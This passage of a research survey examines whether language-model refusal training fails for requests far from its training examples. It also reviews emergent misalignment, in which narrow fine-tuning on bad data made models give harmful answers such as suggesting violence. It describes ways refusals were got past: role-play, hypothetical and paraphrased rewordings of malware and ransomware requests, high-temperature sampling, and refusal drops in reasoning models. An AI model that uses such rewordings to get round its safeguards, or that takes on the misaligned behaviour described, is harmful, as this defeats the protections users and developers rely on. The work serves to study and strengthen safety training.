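In recent open models, adding an image to a harmful request mostly no longer weakens refusal. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten such models on harmful written requests, with and without a harmful image. The image changed the refusal rate by at most 5 percentage points in seven of them. Refusals fell by 14 points in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 11 in GLM-4.1V 9B, and rose by 10 in Qwen3-VL 2B.

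Responses to borderline requests can change even when the average stays the same. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that even an image unrelated to the request moves the point at which a model starts to refuse, and that telling the model to ignore the image doesn't prevent this. The requests in the ten-model test were clearly harmful, so a small shift might not have affected many of them.

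Refusal rates varied much more when the harm was only in the image. When Li, Zhang and colleagues paired harmful images with a neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown, the models refused between 10% and 93% of the time. When the image contained the harmful request as written words, the models refused between 62% and 100% of the time, and every model refused more often than it did for the ordinary harmful images. Both inputs are images, but the models can read the written words and respond to them much as they would to typed text. Photographs may also leave the intended harm less clear, which would lower refusal rates for a reason unrelated to distance from the training data.

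## Distance tests on other fine-tuned behaviours

Comparisons between languages, or between text and images, rarely measure distance from the refusal examples themselves. In studies of other fine-tuned behaviours, researchers choose the training data, so they can measure how far any prompt is from it. They also choose behaviours that the model almost never shows before training. If the rate of the behaviour before training (h₀) is close to zero for every prompt, the rate afterwards (h₁) directly measures how far the effect of training has spread.

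Most of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) define the term more strictly in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, requiring that the bad behaviour fall outside the subject of the training data and not just reflect a loss of ability. They compared models trained on bad answers with controls trained on good answers to the same prompts. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the effect depends on the content of the answers, not just on fine-tuning.

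### Distance and emergent misalignment

Li and colleagues tested whether distance predicts which prompts bring out the bad behaviour. They fine-tuned four models on insecure code, four on bad medical advice, two on reckless advice about extreme sports and two on risky financial advice. These 12 models were made from six starting models with 14 to 32 billion parameters.

For test prompts, they sampled 2,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. They gave each question to a small model with an instruction to be evil, and kept the 822 that drew a clearly harmful answer. This removed questions that can't be answered harmfully, such as a request to repeat a sentence.

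They measured each test prompt's centroid distance in the model's activations before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the model answered each prompt once, and GPT-5.4 scored the answers for harm from 0 to 100. The rank correlation between distance and harm was negative in all 12 settings and averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

For refusal training, the distance hypothesis predicts a positive correlation instead, because the training makes harmful answers less likely nearby.

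Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data while keeping its content. They rewrote bad advice as code, for example by putting a false claim about blood donation into a program, and rewrote insecure code as advice. Changing the format cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. For the advice datasets, this fits the distance hypothesis, since most test questions were conversational and code is farther from them than advice is. But a model may also learn less about giving bad advice when the advice is inside a program, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

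### How much of the correlation is due to distance

If the scatter within Li and colleagues' bins is random, the binning formula given earlier implies a correlation of only about −0.2 for single prompts, rather than −0.73. The true correlation could be stronger, because some of the scatter between bins may come from a curved relationship rather than chance.

Li and colleagues also reported the correlation from whichever layer gave the strongest one in each setting. Picking the best of dozens of layers tends to make the correlation look stronger than it is. The models before fine-tuning seem to have been measured at the same layers, not at their own best ones, so their correlations didn't get the same boost. The choice of layer probably doesn't explain much of the result, since the correlation was clearly negative across many layers.

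GPT-5.4's harm scores are rough. On 200 answers that Li and colleagues scored by hand, the rank correlation between the hand scores and GPT-5.4's was 0.60. Two other AI judges agreed with GPT-5.4 about as closely as the hand scores did. Random scoring errors can't explain the correlation with distance, because they would weaken it, but a systematic error could, for instance if GPT-5.4 tended to give higher harm scores to advice than to other kinds of answer.

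A more serious problem is that some prompts, such as requests for advice on a risky investment, can get a harmful answer more easily than others, such as requests for a translation. For the three advice datasets, which account for eight of the 12 settings, the more open-ended prompts were also closer to the training data. The control before fine-tuning doesn't remove this problem, because a model with little tendency to cause harm may answer every prompt safely. The differences between prompts would then appear only once training had made the model harmful.

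Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found independent evidence that the opportunity a prompt gives for misaligned answers matters. They had a language model rate, without seeing any answers, how much room each prompt left for a coherent but misaligned answer. Prompts with higher ratings tended to get more misaligned answers after harmful fine-tuning.

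The insecure-code settings give a cleaner test because the open-ended prompts weren't much closer to the training data. Li and colleagues also made the same four models harmful without fine-tuning, by instructing them to be evil or by showing them eight evil answers. If opportunity for harm explained the correlation, the correlation should appear under these methods too. The table gives the rank correlations between harm and distance from the insecure code across all 2,000 questions.

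| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Instructed to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

For Qwen3.5 and Gemma, this is strong evidence that the fine-tuning data determined where the harm appeared. For OLMo, an instruction to be evil produced as strong a correlation as the fine-tuning did, so distance may partly be a proxy for some other property of the prompts.

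Askin and colleagues built 12 datasets by crossing three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), then fine-tuned a model on bad answers from each. Misalignment usually spread more to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same subject. They found the same pattern in an artificial language where they controlled both kinds of similarity. A distance measure that mostly reflects subject could therefore be poor at ranking prompts by how likely misalignment is to spread to them.

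### Where a single distance fails

Li and colleagues next took eight questions and made 200 variants by adding random tokens to the end. These additions barely affected the meaning, but the fine-tuned models' harm scores had an average spread of 52 to 74 points across the variants of a question. Distance from the training centroid didn't predict which variants would be worse, and it did little better on 100 paraphrases.

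To find a better predictor, they fitted a direction in the activations of the model before fine-tuning. For a prompt with activations x, and a training centroid μ, the predicted harm is

(x − μ) · v

They fitted the vector v to the fine-tuned model's harm scores on the 822 original prompts, using ridge regression, which minimizes the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on the length of v. The table compares both predictors' rank correlations with harm, which would be strongly negative for a good distance measure and strongly positive for a good fitted direction.

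| Model and training data | Distance, random endings | Direction, random endings | Distance, paraphrases | Direction, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, medical | −0.06 | 0.53 | −0.23 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B, code | −0.10 | 0.55 | −0.03 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, code | −0.12 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The activations therefore contained information about which variants would be worse, but measuring only distance discarded it. Two prompts can be equally far from the centroid in different directions, and only one of those directions may matter for harm. However, researchers can calculate the fitted direction only after the fine-tuned model has answered hundreds of prompts.

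*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* supports the same conclusion for individual questions. It used the model's activations on each question before fine-tuning, measured along 150 directions, to predict how harmless the answers would be afterwards. On questions left out of the fitting, the predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation in harmlessness, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.45 to 0.7. This method also needed scores from the fine-tuned model.

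The choice of distance formula can reverse the result. For Gemma trained on insecure code, straight-line (L2) distance correlated positively with harm, while cosine distance correlated negatively. Gemma's activation vectors pointed in nearly the same direction but differed greatly in length, so L2 distance mostly measured length, and longer vectors happened to go with more harm.

### Activations compared with text

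The evidence that activations predict better than text comes from two different experiments. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied desirable behaviours, using 66 values, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They trained separate copies of four base models on each of 49 of these values, one set with supervised fine-tuning and another with preference learning, and measured how all 66 values changed in each copy.

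If a is a model's score on a value before training and a′ its score afterwards, the effect is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) when the score rises, and (a′ − a) / a when it falls

G is therefore 1 when training closes the whole remaining gap and −1 when it eliminates the behaviour. Liu and colleagues then tested whether the similarity of two values predicts how much training on one changes the other. Similarity between text embeddings of the values' definitions barely predicted this, with an average rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods based on activations reached 0.45. One of these represents a value by the difference between the model's average activations on answers that support it and on answers that oppose it.

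Some of this gap comes from the text the researchers gave the text-embedding model. When they used examples of supporting and opposing answers instead of definitions, its predictions improved substantially, though activations still did better. No similarity score could have reached a correlation of 1, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may increase caution more than training on caution increases honesty. Liu and colleagues put the highest possible correlation at 0.89.

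Kwon and colleagues studied when a hidden behaviour returns. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on bad advice, and every training example included a system prompt instructing the model to be malicious. This technique, called inoculation prompting, ties the bad behaviour to the prompt. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the malicious one. Kwon and colleagues then tried 18 system prompts and compared how often each one brought the behaviour back with how similar the activations it produced were to those from training. They repeated the experiment with 20 prompts and a harmless behaviour, writing in capital letters.

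| Behaviour | Model | Activation similarity | Text-embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

An instruction not to use capital letters is close in wording and subject to an instruction to use them, but it has the opposite effect. A request to write like a town crier shares almost no words with the training prompt, yet it might well produce capitals.

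These correlations are uncertain. With 18 prompts, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.67 runs from about 0.3 to 0.9, although averaging over five training datasets reduces the uncertainty somewhat. The activations come from the fine-tuned models, at the layer with the best correlation, so the earlier caution about activations from trained models applies here too.

### Measured behaviour as a rival predictor

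A developer could measure how a model behaves on some prompts and use that, instead of distance, to predict how it behaves on others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice or to agree excessively with the user. For each model, they compared how often it showed the behaviour in the training domain, such as medicine, with how often it did so in another domain, such as home repairs. They varied the learning rate and other settings, so the models learned the behaviour much more thoroughly in some runs than in others.

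The two rates followed a nearly straight line after a probit transformation. This converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. If p_in is the rate in the training domain and p_out the rate in the other domain, the relationship is

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where Φ⁻¹ is the transformation, α is the line's intercept and β its slope. For example, suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. As the rate of unsafe advice in medicine rises from 16% to 50% to 84%, the predicted rate in home repairs rises from 14% to 31% to 54%. The behaviour spreads further as the model learns it better, but the other domain increasingly lags behind.

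Lines fitted to all five models together explained at least 90% of the variation in each of the 14 pairs of domains in the main analysis. In a harder test, lines fitted to four models were used to predict the fifth. These lines explained a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for excessive agreement, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points for both. In seven of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line did worse than guessing the fifth model's own average.

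An error of ten points is small enough for some forecasts, but the line doesn't rank prompts within a domain, and fitting it requires measurements of other models in both domains. The forecast also applies only to the judge that produced the rates. In the same set of answers, 25.4% were classified as unsafe under the main type of safety instructions, but only 4.3% under the scoring rules from the original work on emergent misalignment.

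Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the spread depends on which layers are updated, as well as on the training data. For unsafe advice, updating only a model's last three layers gave a lower slope than updating only its first three in all ten pairs of domains. From medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. Distances calculated before training would be the same in both cases, so they couldn't predict the difference.

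The study of values allows a direct comparison between distance and measured behaviour. The effects of training in one model correlated with the effects in another at 0.76 on average, well above the 0.45 that Liu and colleagues got from activations. The correlation was 0.87 to 0.94 when both models had the same type of training and 0.58 to 0.69 when they didn't. However, measuring the effects takes 49 fine-tuning runs on the other model, while using activations takes none.

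Measurements from other models don't always give better predictions. In *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the task was to predict whether a dataset would increase a particular bad behaviour in a model. The best system used a language model to rate the training data, and combined those ratings with how often the behaviour had emerged in earlier experiments and how often the target model already showed it. It ranked a real increase above a non-increase 80% of the time. It did better than a language model that was given data on how weaker models had behaved after training on the same dataset, perhaps because the language model used that information badly.

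The system's most useful signal was how strongly the dataset encouraged misbehaviour of any kind, which mattered much more than how well the dataset matched the particular behaviour. This is evidence against a simple distance rule, at least for predicting which behaviours emerge.

Distance therefore seems most useful before training, when there is no finished model to test, and for choosing which of many varied prompts to test first. Once a model exists, testing it on some prompts and fitting a predictor to the results will probably work better.

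### From these results to refusal

The argument that refusal training should also fail at a distance has four premises:

1. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples changes a model's answers most on prompts whose activations are close to those examples.
2. This also holds when the examples teach refusal.
3. Some harmful requests are far from all the refusal examples.
4. Without an effect from refusal training, the model would answer those requests harmfully.

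If all four premises are true, harmful compliance should rise with distance. Li and colleagues provide fairly good evidence for the first when the prompts cover many subjects, but not when the prompts are variants of one question.

The second premise has some support. The simplified calculation for a single training step doesn't depend on what the example teaches. Xue and colleagues found that learned refusals of harmless requests became less common with distance from the training data. Activations also partly predicted the spread of desirable values, but Liu and colleagues had excluded values whose opposite a model would refuse to demonstrate, such as never helping with biological weapons, so their results provide little evidence about the refusals that matter most.

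Some evidence also counts against distance as a predictor. Askin and colleagues took models they had made misaligned with one of their 12 datasets and fine-tuned them on good answers from each dataset in turn. Most of these datasets brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. Good behaviour thus spread largely regardless of distance, as refusal sometimes does after narrow training. However, the models had been well behaved before the harmful fine-tuning, so the good answers may have restored old behaviour instead of teaching something new.

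### Broad safety training

The third premise is doubtful for production models, because their developers train them to refuse many kinds of harmful requests. Even Tülu 3, a public training mixture, takes about 5% of its examples from the safety dataset WildGuardMix and 1% from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply carry out. A harmful request that is far from one of these examples may be close to another.

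The centroid is also a poorer reference point for broad training data than for Li's narrow datasets, so nearest-neighbour distance would be a better choice.

Finally, if every request is fairly close to some training example, distances vary less and so explain less of the variation in failure. Suppose distance and failure have a correlation of 0.7, and broader training halves the standard deviation of the distances. If the slope and the unexplained variation stay the same, the correlation falls to about 0.44. Distance could therefore affect refusal just as strongly but be less useful for predicting which requests fail. Broad training weakens the third premise without refuting it, because a request in a format that the developers overlooked could still be far from every example.

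### Refusals that came first

The fourth premise fails when a model already refuses. Before harmful fine-tuning, a model with safety training almost never gives the kind of answer that Li and colleagues were looking for. But a small refusal fine-tune usually starts with a model that already refuses often. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that in five models with safety training, harmful fine-tuning cut the probability of opening with a refusal from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07.

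Existing refusals can make the effect of new training seem to shrink with distance. Suppose a model already refuses 60% of the requests near the new training examples and 90% of those far away. The new training then makes it refuse half of the requests it still answers, at every distance. Refusals rise by 20 percentage points nearby and only 5 far away, although the training worked equally well in both places. If the model had started with more refusals nearby, the same training would seem to work better at a distance.

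Wang's planned test has this problem, but Liu and colleagues avoided much of it in their study of values. Before preference learning, they trained base models to follow instructions using a version of Tülu 3 from which they had removed examples relevant to any of the values. They kept 1,079 of the 10,313 WildGuardMix examples they screened. A refusal study could remove the refusals from the instruction data in the same way, measure how often the resulting model still refuses each request, and then add refusal examples at known distances.

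## Smooth decline or sharp drop

A study that added refusal examples at known distances could also show whether refusal declines smoothly or drops suddenly, which a rank correlation can't. If the decline is smooth, a developer who has tested prompts at distances of 0.3 and 0.5 can reasonably guess the results at 0.4 or 0.55, but if the drop is sudden, good results up to 0.5 may not predict the results at 0.55.

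### One request and many requests

Suppose a tester rewords a harmful request in steps, so that each version is slightly farther from the training data than the last. Let pᵢ(d) be the probability that the model refuses request i at distance d. The decline is smooth if pᵢ falls only a little over any small increase in distance, and sharp if it falls a lot over some small increase, for example by at least 50 percentage points over 0.05. Those numbers are arbitrary, but researchers need to choose some before they look at the results.

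For a population of N requests, the curve is the average

R(d) = (1/N) Σ pᵢ(d)

and it can have a different shape from the curves that make it up. Suppose a model always refuses a request up to some threshold distance and always answers it beyond that. Each request has its own threshold, and the thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Then

R(d) = 1 − Φ((d − 0.5) / 0.15)

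where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Average refusal is 98% at a distance of 0.2, 50% at 0.5 and 2% at 0.8. Even where the average is steepest, it falls by only 13 points over 0.05. The average is smooth although every request has a cliff.

A second model could have the same average without any cliffs, if the probability of refusing each request followed that gradual curve. The two models would look identical in a test that tried each request once, but not to a user who can keep trying:

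| Distance | Average refusal rate, both models | Requests answered at least once in 100 tries, separate thresholds | Requests answered at least once in 100 tries, gradual decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% | 2% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 2% | 98% | 100% |

A sharp drop in the average is more informative than a smooth decline. The fall in R over any interval is the average of the falls in the individual curves, so if R drops by 50 points between 0.50 and 0.55, at least some requests must drop sharply there. This only holds if researchers test the same requests at every distance. If all the prompts beyond 0.6 are translations, for example, a drop at 0.6 may be due to the change of language.

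The shape also depends on the distance measure. Squaring every distance would leave the rank correlation unchanged but make the curve steeper in some places and flatter in others. An imprecise measure can also hide a sharp drop that all requests share. Suppose the model switches from refusal to compliance at exactly 0.5 for every request on the distance that determines refusal, and that distance differs from the embedding distance by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.15. Average refusal plotted against embedding distance would then follow the same gradual curve as before.

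### How a test can create or hide a cliff

Many safety tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. This can make a smooth decline in refusal look like a sharp drop. If the probability of opening with a refusal falls steadily from 90% to 10%, and the only alternative is to comply, the model refuses every time until the probability falls below 50% and never after that. Greedy decoding can also hide a decline, because the model still refuses every time if the probability falls from 99% to 60%.

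The alternative is to sample, picking each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) sampled answers to prompts that models had refused under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 2, far above normal settings, 43% of the samples departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer began with a known refusal phrase. Sampling can also change results at ordinary temperatures. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass text through the same layers several times. With a single pass, one model's "refusal gap" was 0.133 under greedy decoding but averaged 0.029 over three sampled runs at a temperature of 0.7.

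*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much refusals vary when the prompt stays the same. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each prompt 20 times per model, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. An AI judge labeled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got more than one label across the 20 runs. At a temperature of 1, 13% to 24% of the prompts changed label across the five seeds. Even under greedy decoding, 5% to 12% did, partly because of tiny numerical differences in the computation and partly because the judge sometimes gave identical answers different labels.

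Larsen recommends more samples at higher temperatures so that the majority label is reliable. That makes sense for deciding whether a model usually refuses a prompt, but majority labels would make a gradual decline look steeper. With 11 answers per prompt, if the refusal rate fell from 60% to 40%, the share of prompts labeled as refusals would fall from 75% to 25%. To find the shape of the decline, researchers need to keep the proportion of each prompt's answers that were refusals.

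A yes-or-no judge has a similar effect. If answers become steadily more harmful with distance, a judge with a cutoff halfway up the scale labels answers just below it safe and answers just above it harmful. Partial answers are common enough for this to matter. The share of prompts that changed label fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as compliance, and to 11.4% when he counted it as refusal. The choice of judge also matters. When two judges labelled the same 35,005 answers, one called 87% of them refusals and the other 80%. If partial answers become common at a certain distance, two judges could put the drop in different places.

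Sorting prompts into wide bins can hide a sharp drop. Suppose refusal is 95% up to a distance of 0.5 and 15% beyond it. Three bins centred on 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, each 0.2 wide, would give rates of 95%, 55% and 15%, which looks like a steady decline. Bins with equal numbers of prompts can make a steady decline look like a sharp drop where prompts are sparse. If refusal falls by 10 points per 0.1, bins with average distances of 0.20, 0.22, 0.25 and 0.70 would have rates of 80%, 78%, 75% and 30%. On a chart that spaces the bins evenly, refusal would seem to drop sharply at the last bin.

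These problems also affect studies of other tasks. Ievtushenko and colleagues describe their results for vulnerable code as a continuous gradient, but ten bins can't show whether individual snippets have thresholds. Li and colleagues used greedy decoding and averaged harm scores over bins of up to 20 prompts. A bin with an average score of 50 could contain 20 moderately harmful answers, or ten harmless ones and ten extremely harmful ones.

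A better test would sample repeatedly at finely spaced distances. For example, researchers could take 50 requests, write three rewordings of each request at each of 20 distances spaced 0.02 apart, and sample 20 answers to every rewording. That is 60,000 answers, fewer than the 70,080 that Larsen collected. Each distance needs several rewordings because a single one might fail for a reason unrelated to distance.

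### Small changes to refused requests

Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, looked for failures among close variants of requests that a model refuses. He tested GPT-4o on 65 harmful requests and GPT-4.1 on 66, mostly for malicious software or accompanying text. Both models have since been superseded. After confirming that the model refused each request, he made 25 variants of it. Some gave the model a role or made the request hypothetical, while others made the request more abstract or changed its level of detail. He labelled the answers by hand and counted partial or full compliance as an "escape" from refusal.

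GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the variants and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. Yet 28% of the original requests to GPT-4o and 32% of those to GPT-4.1 had at least one variant that the model did not refuse. Heverin concludes that high average refusal rates hide a lot of local instability.

Each request had 25 variants that could escape refusal, which makes the contrast less surprising. If every variant had had the same 4.4% chance of escaping refusal by GPT-4o, about 67% of requests would have had at least one escape. For GPT-4.1, the figure would have been 74%. The actual figures are less than half as high, so the escapes were concentrated in a minority of requests, which averaged about four each.

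Escape rates varied widely with what was requested but only slightly with the type of rewording. Variants of requests for ransomware text escaped 16% of the time with GPT-4o and 24% with GPT-4.1, while no variant of a request for malware code escaped with either model. This difference between requests fits the threshold example, in which some requests fail much closer to the training data than others, but it would also appear if the models were less likely to refuse requests for ransomware text at any distance.

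The study is weak evidence about very small distances. Heverin didn't measure how far any variant was from the original request or from the training data. Some variants asked for a high-level description instead of the harmful material itself, so an answer might have been a reasonable response to a milder request. Partial answers made up 22% of GPT-4o's escapes and 32% of GPT-4.1's. He also seems to have run each variant only once, and he doesn't report running the unchanged requests 25 times as a control, so some of the escapes could be due to chance rather than the rewording.

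Addepalli and colleagues ran a control of this kind by asking each unchanged seed question 100 times at a temperature of 0.5. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer at least once for 3% of the seeds, compared with 67% when it was given 1,000 close paraphrases of each seed. Asking each unchanged question 1,000 times could raise the 3% to at most about 30%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the failures on paraphrases. Mistral 7B gave a harmful answer at least once for 70% of the seeds when the unchanged question was repeated.

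Failures close to a refused request therefore seem to be real, at least in GPT-4o, but they don't show whether the decline is smooth or sharp. In the invented example, the model answers 2% of prompts at a distance of 0.2 whether refusal stops abruptly at a different threshold for each request or declines gradually for all of them. Running each successful variant another 20 times would help distinguish these cases. If the model always answers the variant, it has probably passed a threshold, and if the model answers it only occasionally, the decline is probably more gradual.

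Models with similar overall refusal rates can also differ in how their refusals are distributed among similar prompts. In Anonto and colleagues' study of harmless paraphrases, Mistral 7B wrongly refused 4.7% of prompts and Mistral Nemo 4.8%. But 41% of Mistral 7B's refusals exceeded the study's cutoff for inconsistency with nearby accepted prompts, compared with 21% of Mistral Nemo's. The inconsistency score partly measures how different the refused and accepted prompts are, token by token, so a high score doesn't necessarily indicate a sharp drop.

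### The shape of published curves

In the study by Xue and colleagues, Llama 2's refusal rate, with all the weight on refusals, barely changed over the first two rewrites of the training requests and then fell by 30 points at the third. This looks like a sharp drop, but the decline may be smooth because the rewrites aren't evenly spaced in distance. If the third moved the requests about 13 times as far as the second did, the refusal rate would have fallen in a straight line across those two rewrites.

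The shape of the curve must depend partly on the model or its training, not just on uneven spacing. When Llama 3's training also included benign examples, the fall at the third rewrite was only three times the fall at the second. The requests were the same in both cases, so no single set of text distances could make both curves straight. The curves may differ because a model trained only to refuse starts so far above the point of indecision that its refusals can weaken considerably before the refusal rate changes. But four points can't show whether the last fall was sudden, because it could have happened anywhere between the second and third rewrites.

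Addepalli and colleagues report a rough "transition" near a cosine similarity of 0.7, based on one plot for one model, GPT-3.5. Their success rate tends to fall when there are fewer rewordings to try, so a quick drop in the number of rewordings above a similarity of 0.7 could produce the transition by itself.

Steering experiments, where the horizontal axis is better controlled, suggest that the curve's shape may depend on the type of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) added refusal directions to a model's activations at several strengths. With directions for refusals on safety or content-policy grounds, the refusal rate rose steeply and levelled off early. It rose more gradually with directions for refusals made because the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. Steering strength isn't the same as distance from the training data, but curves plotted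 against distance could also vary by type of refusal. If they do, a curve that pools all refusals would mix several shapes.

### The "refusal cliff" in reasoning models

Some papers use the word "cliff" for a drop within a single response. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a probe to predict refusal from the activations at each token. In several models with weak safety training, the probe's refusal score rose and stayed high during the reasoning, then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Models that were better at refusing showed little or no drop.

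The probe's formula may exaggerate the contrast between the plateau and the drop. It converts the log-odds of refusal into a probability, so log-odds that fall steadily through 6, 4, 2, 0 and −2 become scores of 1.00, 0.98, 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12. But two results suggest that the drop affects behaviour. Switching off a small share of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, brought harmful compliance below 10%. Yin and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on the 700 safety examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000. Harmful compliance on JailbreakBench fell from 32% to 5% in one model and from 31% to 3% in the other.

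In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a drop at the start of the reasoning instead, at the first token the model writes. They compared the strength of refusal-related activations in three reasoning models and in ordinary chat models from the same families. The gap between the two kinds of model widened at that token in all three pairs, by 189%, 100% and 20% on a normalised scale. Making the reasoning begin with a single safety-related word cut harmful compliance from 37% to 4% in one model and from 49% to 20% in another. Both studies tested some of the same models, so the location of the drop seems to depend on how researchers measure refusal. Alternatively, refusal-related activations could weaken at the start, recover during the reasoning and weaken again at the end.

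A prompt's distance from the training data stays the same throughout the response, so neither drop shows that refusal falls sharply as distance increases. Either drop could occur on prompts close to the model's refusal examples as well as on distant ones. The drop within a response would be related to distance if it were larger for more distant prompts. Researchers could check this by plotting the size of the drop against each prompt's distance from known refusal examples.

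## Why distant requests are often still refused

Refusal rates sometimes don't seem to fall as requests get further from the training data. For example, none of the three AI agents that Talokar and colleagues tested was clearly easier to misuse in Telugu than in English. A result like this could mean that refusal training generalizes far beyond its examples, but several other explanations would also fit.

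### Five explanations

Suppose a developer trains a model on English refusals, including the one about the neighbour's shed, and the model then refuses the French translation. There are at least five possible reasons:

1. The model learned a general notion of harm, which it applies in any language.
2. The distance measure counts differences that have nothing to do with harm. French and English share few words, but the model may process the two requests almost identically.
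3. The model had already learned to refuse such requests in French, from training that the developer didn't disclose or from its pretraining text.
4. The model doesn't understand the request. It may then give a useless reply, which a test that looks only for harmful answers will count as safe.
5. The model refuses anything unfamiliar, including harmless requests in French.

Each explanation makes a further prediction, which a control can check.

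| Explanation | Further prediction | Control |
|---|---|---|
| General notion of harm | The model answers harmless requests that are equally distant | Matched benign prompts at the same distance |
| Irrelevant differences | The refused requests are close to the training data on a measure that ignores those differences | A second distance metric |
| Undisclosed training | The model refused these requests before the training under study | An untrained base model |
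| Incomprehension | The model also fails at harmless tasks in the same form | A comprehension check |
| Blanket refusal | The model refuses harmless requests that are equally distant | Matched benign prompts at the same distance |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. When only the language changes, it is especially hard to tell whether the model has learned a general notion of harm or the distance metric is irrelevant, because a model that represents burglary the same way in French and English fits both explanations. They are easier to distinguish when the kind of harm changes. Harassment and chemical weapons should differ under any reasonable measure of meaning, so a model that learns to refuse one from examples of the other must have learned something general.

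### Harmful and benign prompts, near and far

The table gives invented refusal rates for two models.

| Prompts | Model A, near | Model A, far | Model B, near | Model B, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95% | 85% | 95% | 85% |
| Benign | 5% | 8% | 5% | 80% |

A test with only harmful prompts would give both models the same scores. The benign prompts show that, far from the training data, Model A still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, while Model B refuses nearly everything.

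A simple model can estimate how much of the distant refusal depends on harm. Suppose that a model refuses a share u of all prompts at some distance, whether or not they are harmful, and refuses a share g of the remaining harmful prompts because they are harmful. Its refusal rate is then u on benign prompts and u + (1 − u) · g on harmful ones, so

g = (R_harmful − R_benign) / (1 − R_benign)

where R is the refusal rate on each kind of prompt. For both models, g is 0.95 near the training data. Far from it, g is 0.84 for Model A and 0.25 for Model B. Most of Model B's distant refusals therefore have nothing to do with harm, although it hasn't lost all ability to recognise it.

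The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the benign prompts match the harmful ones. They should have the same language, format, length and subject, and similar vocabulary. The benign refusal rate can be high near the training data, as in the study by Xue and colleagues, so it won't always rise with distance.

The same test could check other explanations with two additions. Running it on the model before refusal training would show which refusals were already there. Recording whether the model answers the distant benign prompts correctly would show whether it understands them. If Model A refuses 8% of them and gives irrelevant replies to another 60%, its 85% refusal rate on harmful prompts is weak evidence of how many harmful requests it would answer if it understood them better.

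### Training on one kind of harm

The most direct evidence of general learning comes from Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. They first fine-tuned Mistral 7B to follow ordinary instructions and gave it no safety training. This "helpful-only" model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of 240 harmful requests.

They then trained copies of it on 1,000 examples each, half of them ordinary and half about safety. The safety examples covered many kinds of harm for "broad" copies, but only harassment or only illegal acts for "narrow" copies. They removed any harassment example that also involved weapons, and any example of an illegal act that also involved misinformation. They tested the harassment copies on chemical and biological requests and the illegal-acts copies on misinformation.

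A larger model wrote the safe answers by revising harmful ones to fit a short "constitution". There were four constitutions, based on consequences, duties, virtues and obedience to humans. These are the ranges of harmful compliance rates across the four:

| Test requests | Helpful-only model | Narrow training on another harm | Broad training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological (42) | 97.6% | 31.9–44.3% (harassment only) | 7.6–13.8% |
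| Misinformation (54) | 90.7% | 13.3–28.9% (illegal acts only) | 3.0–24.1% |

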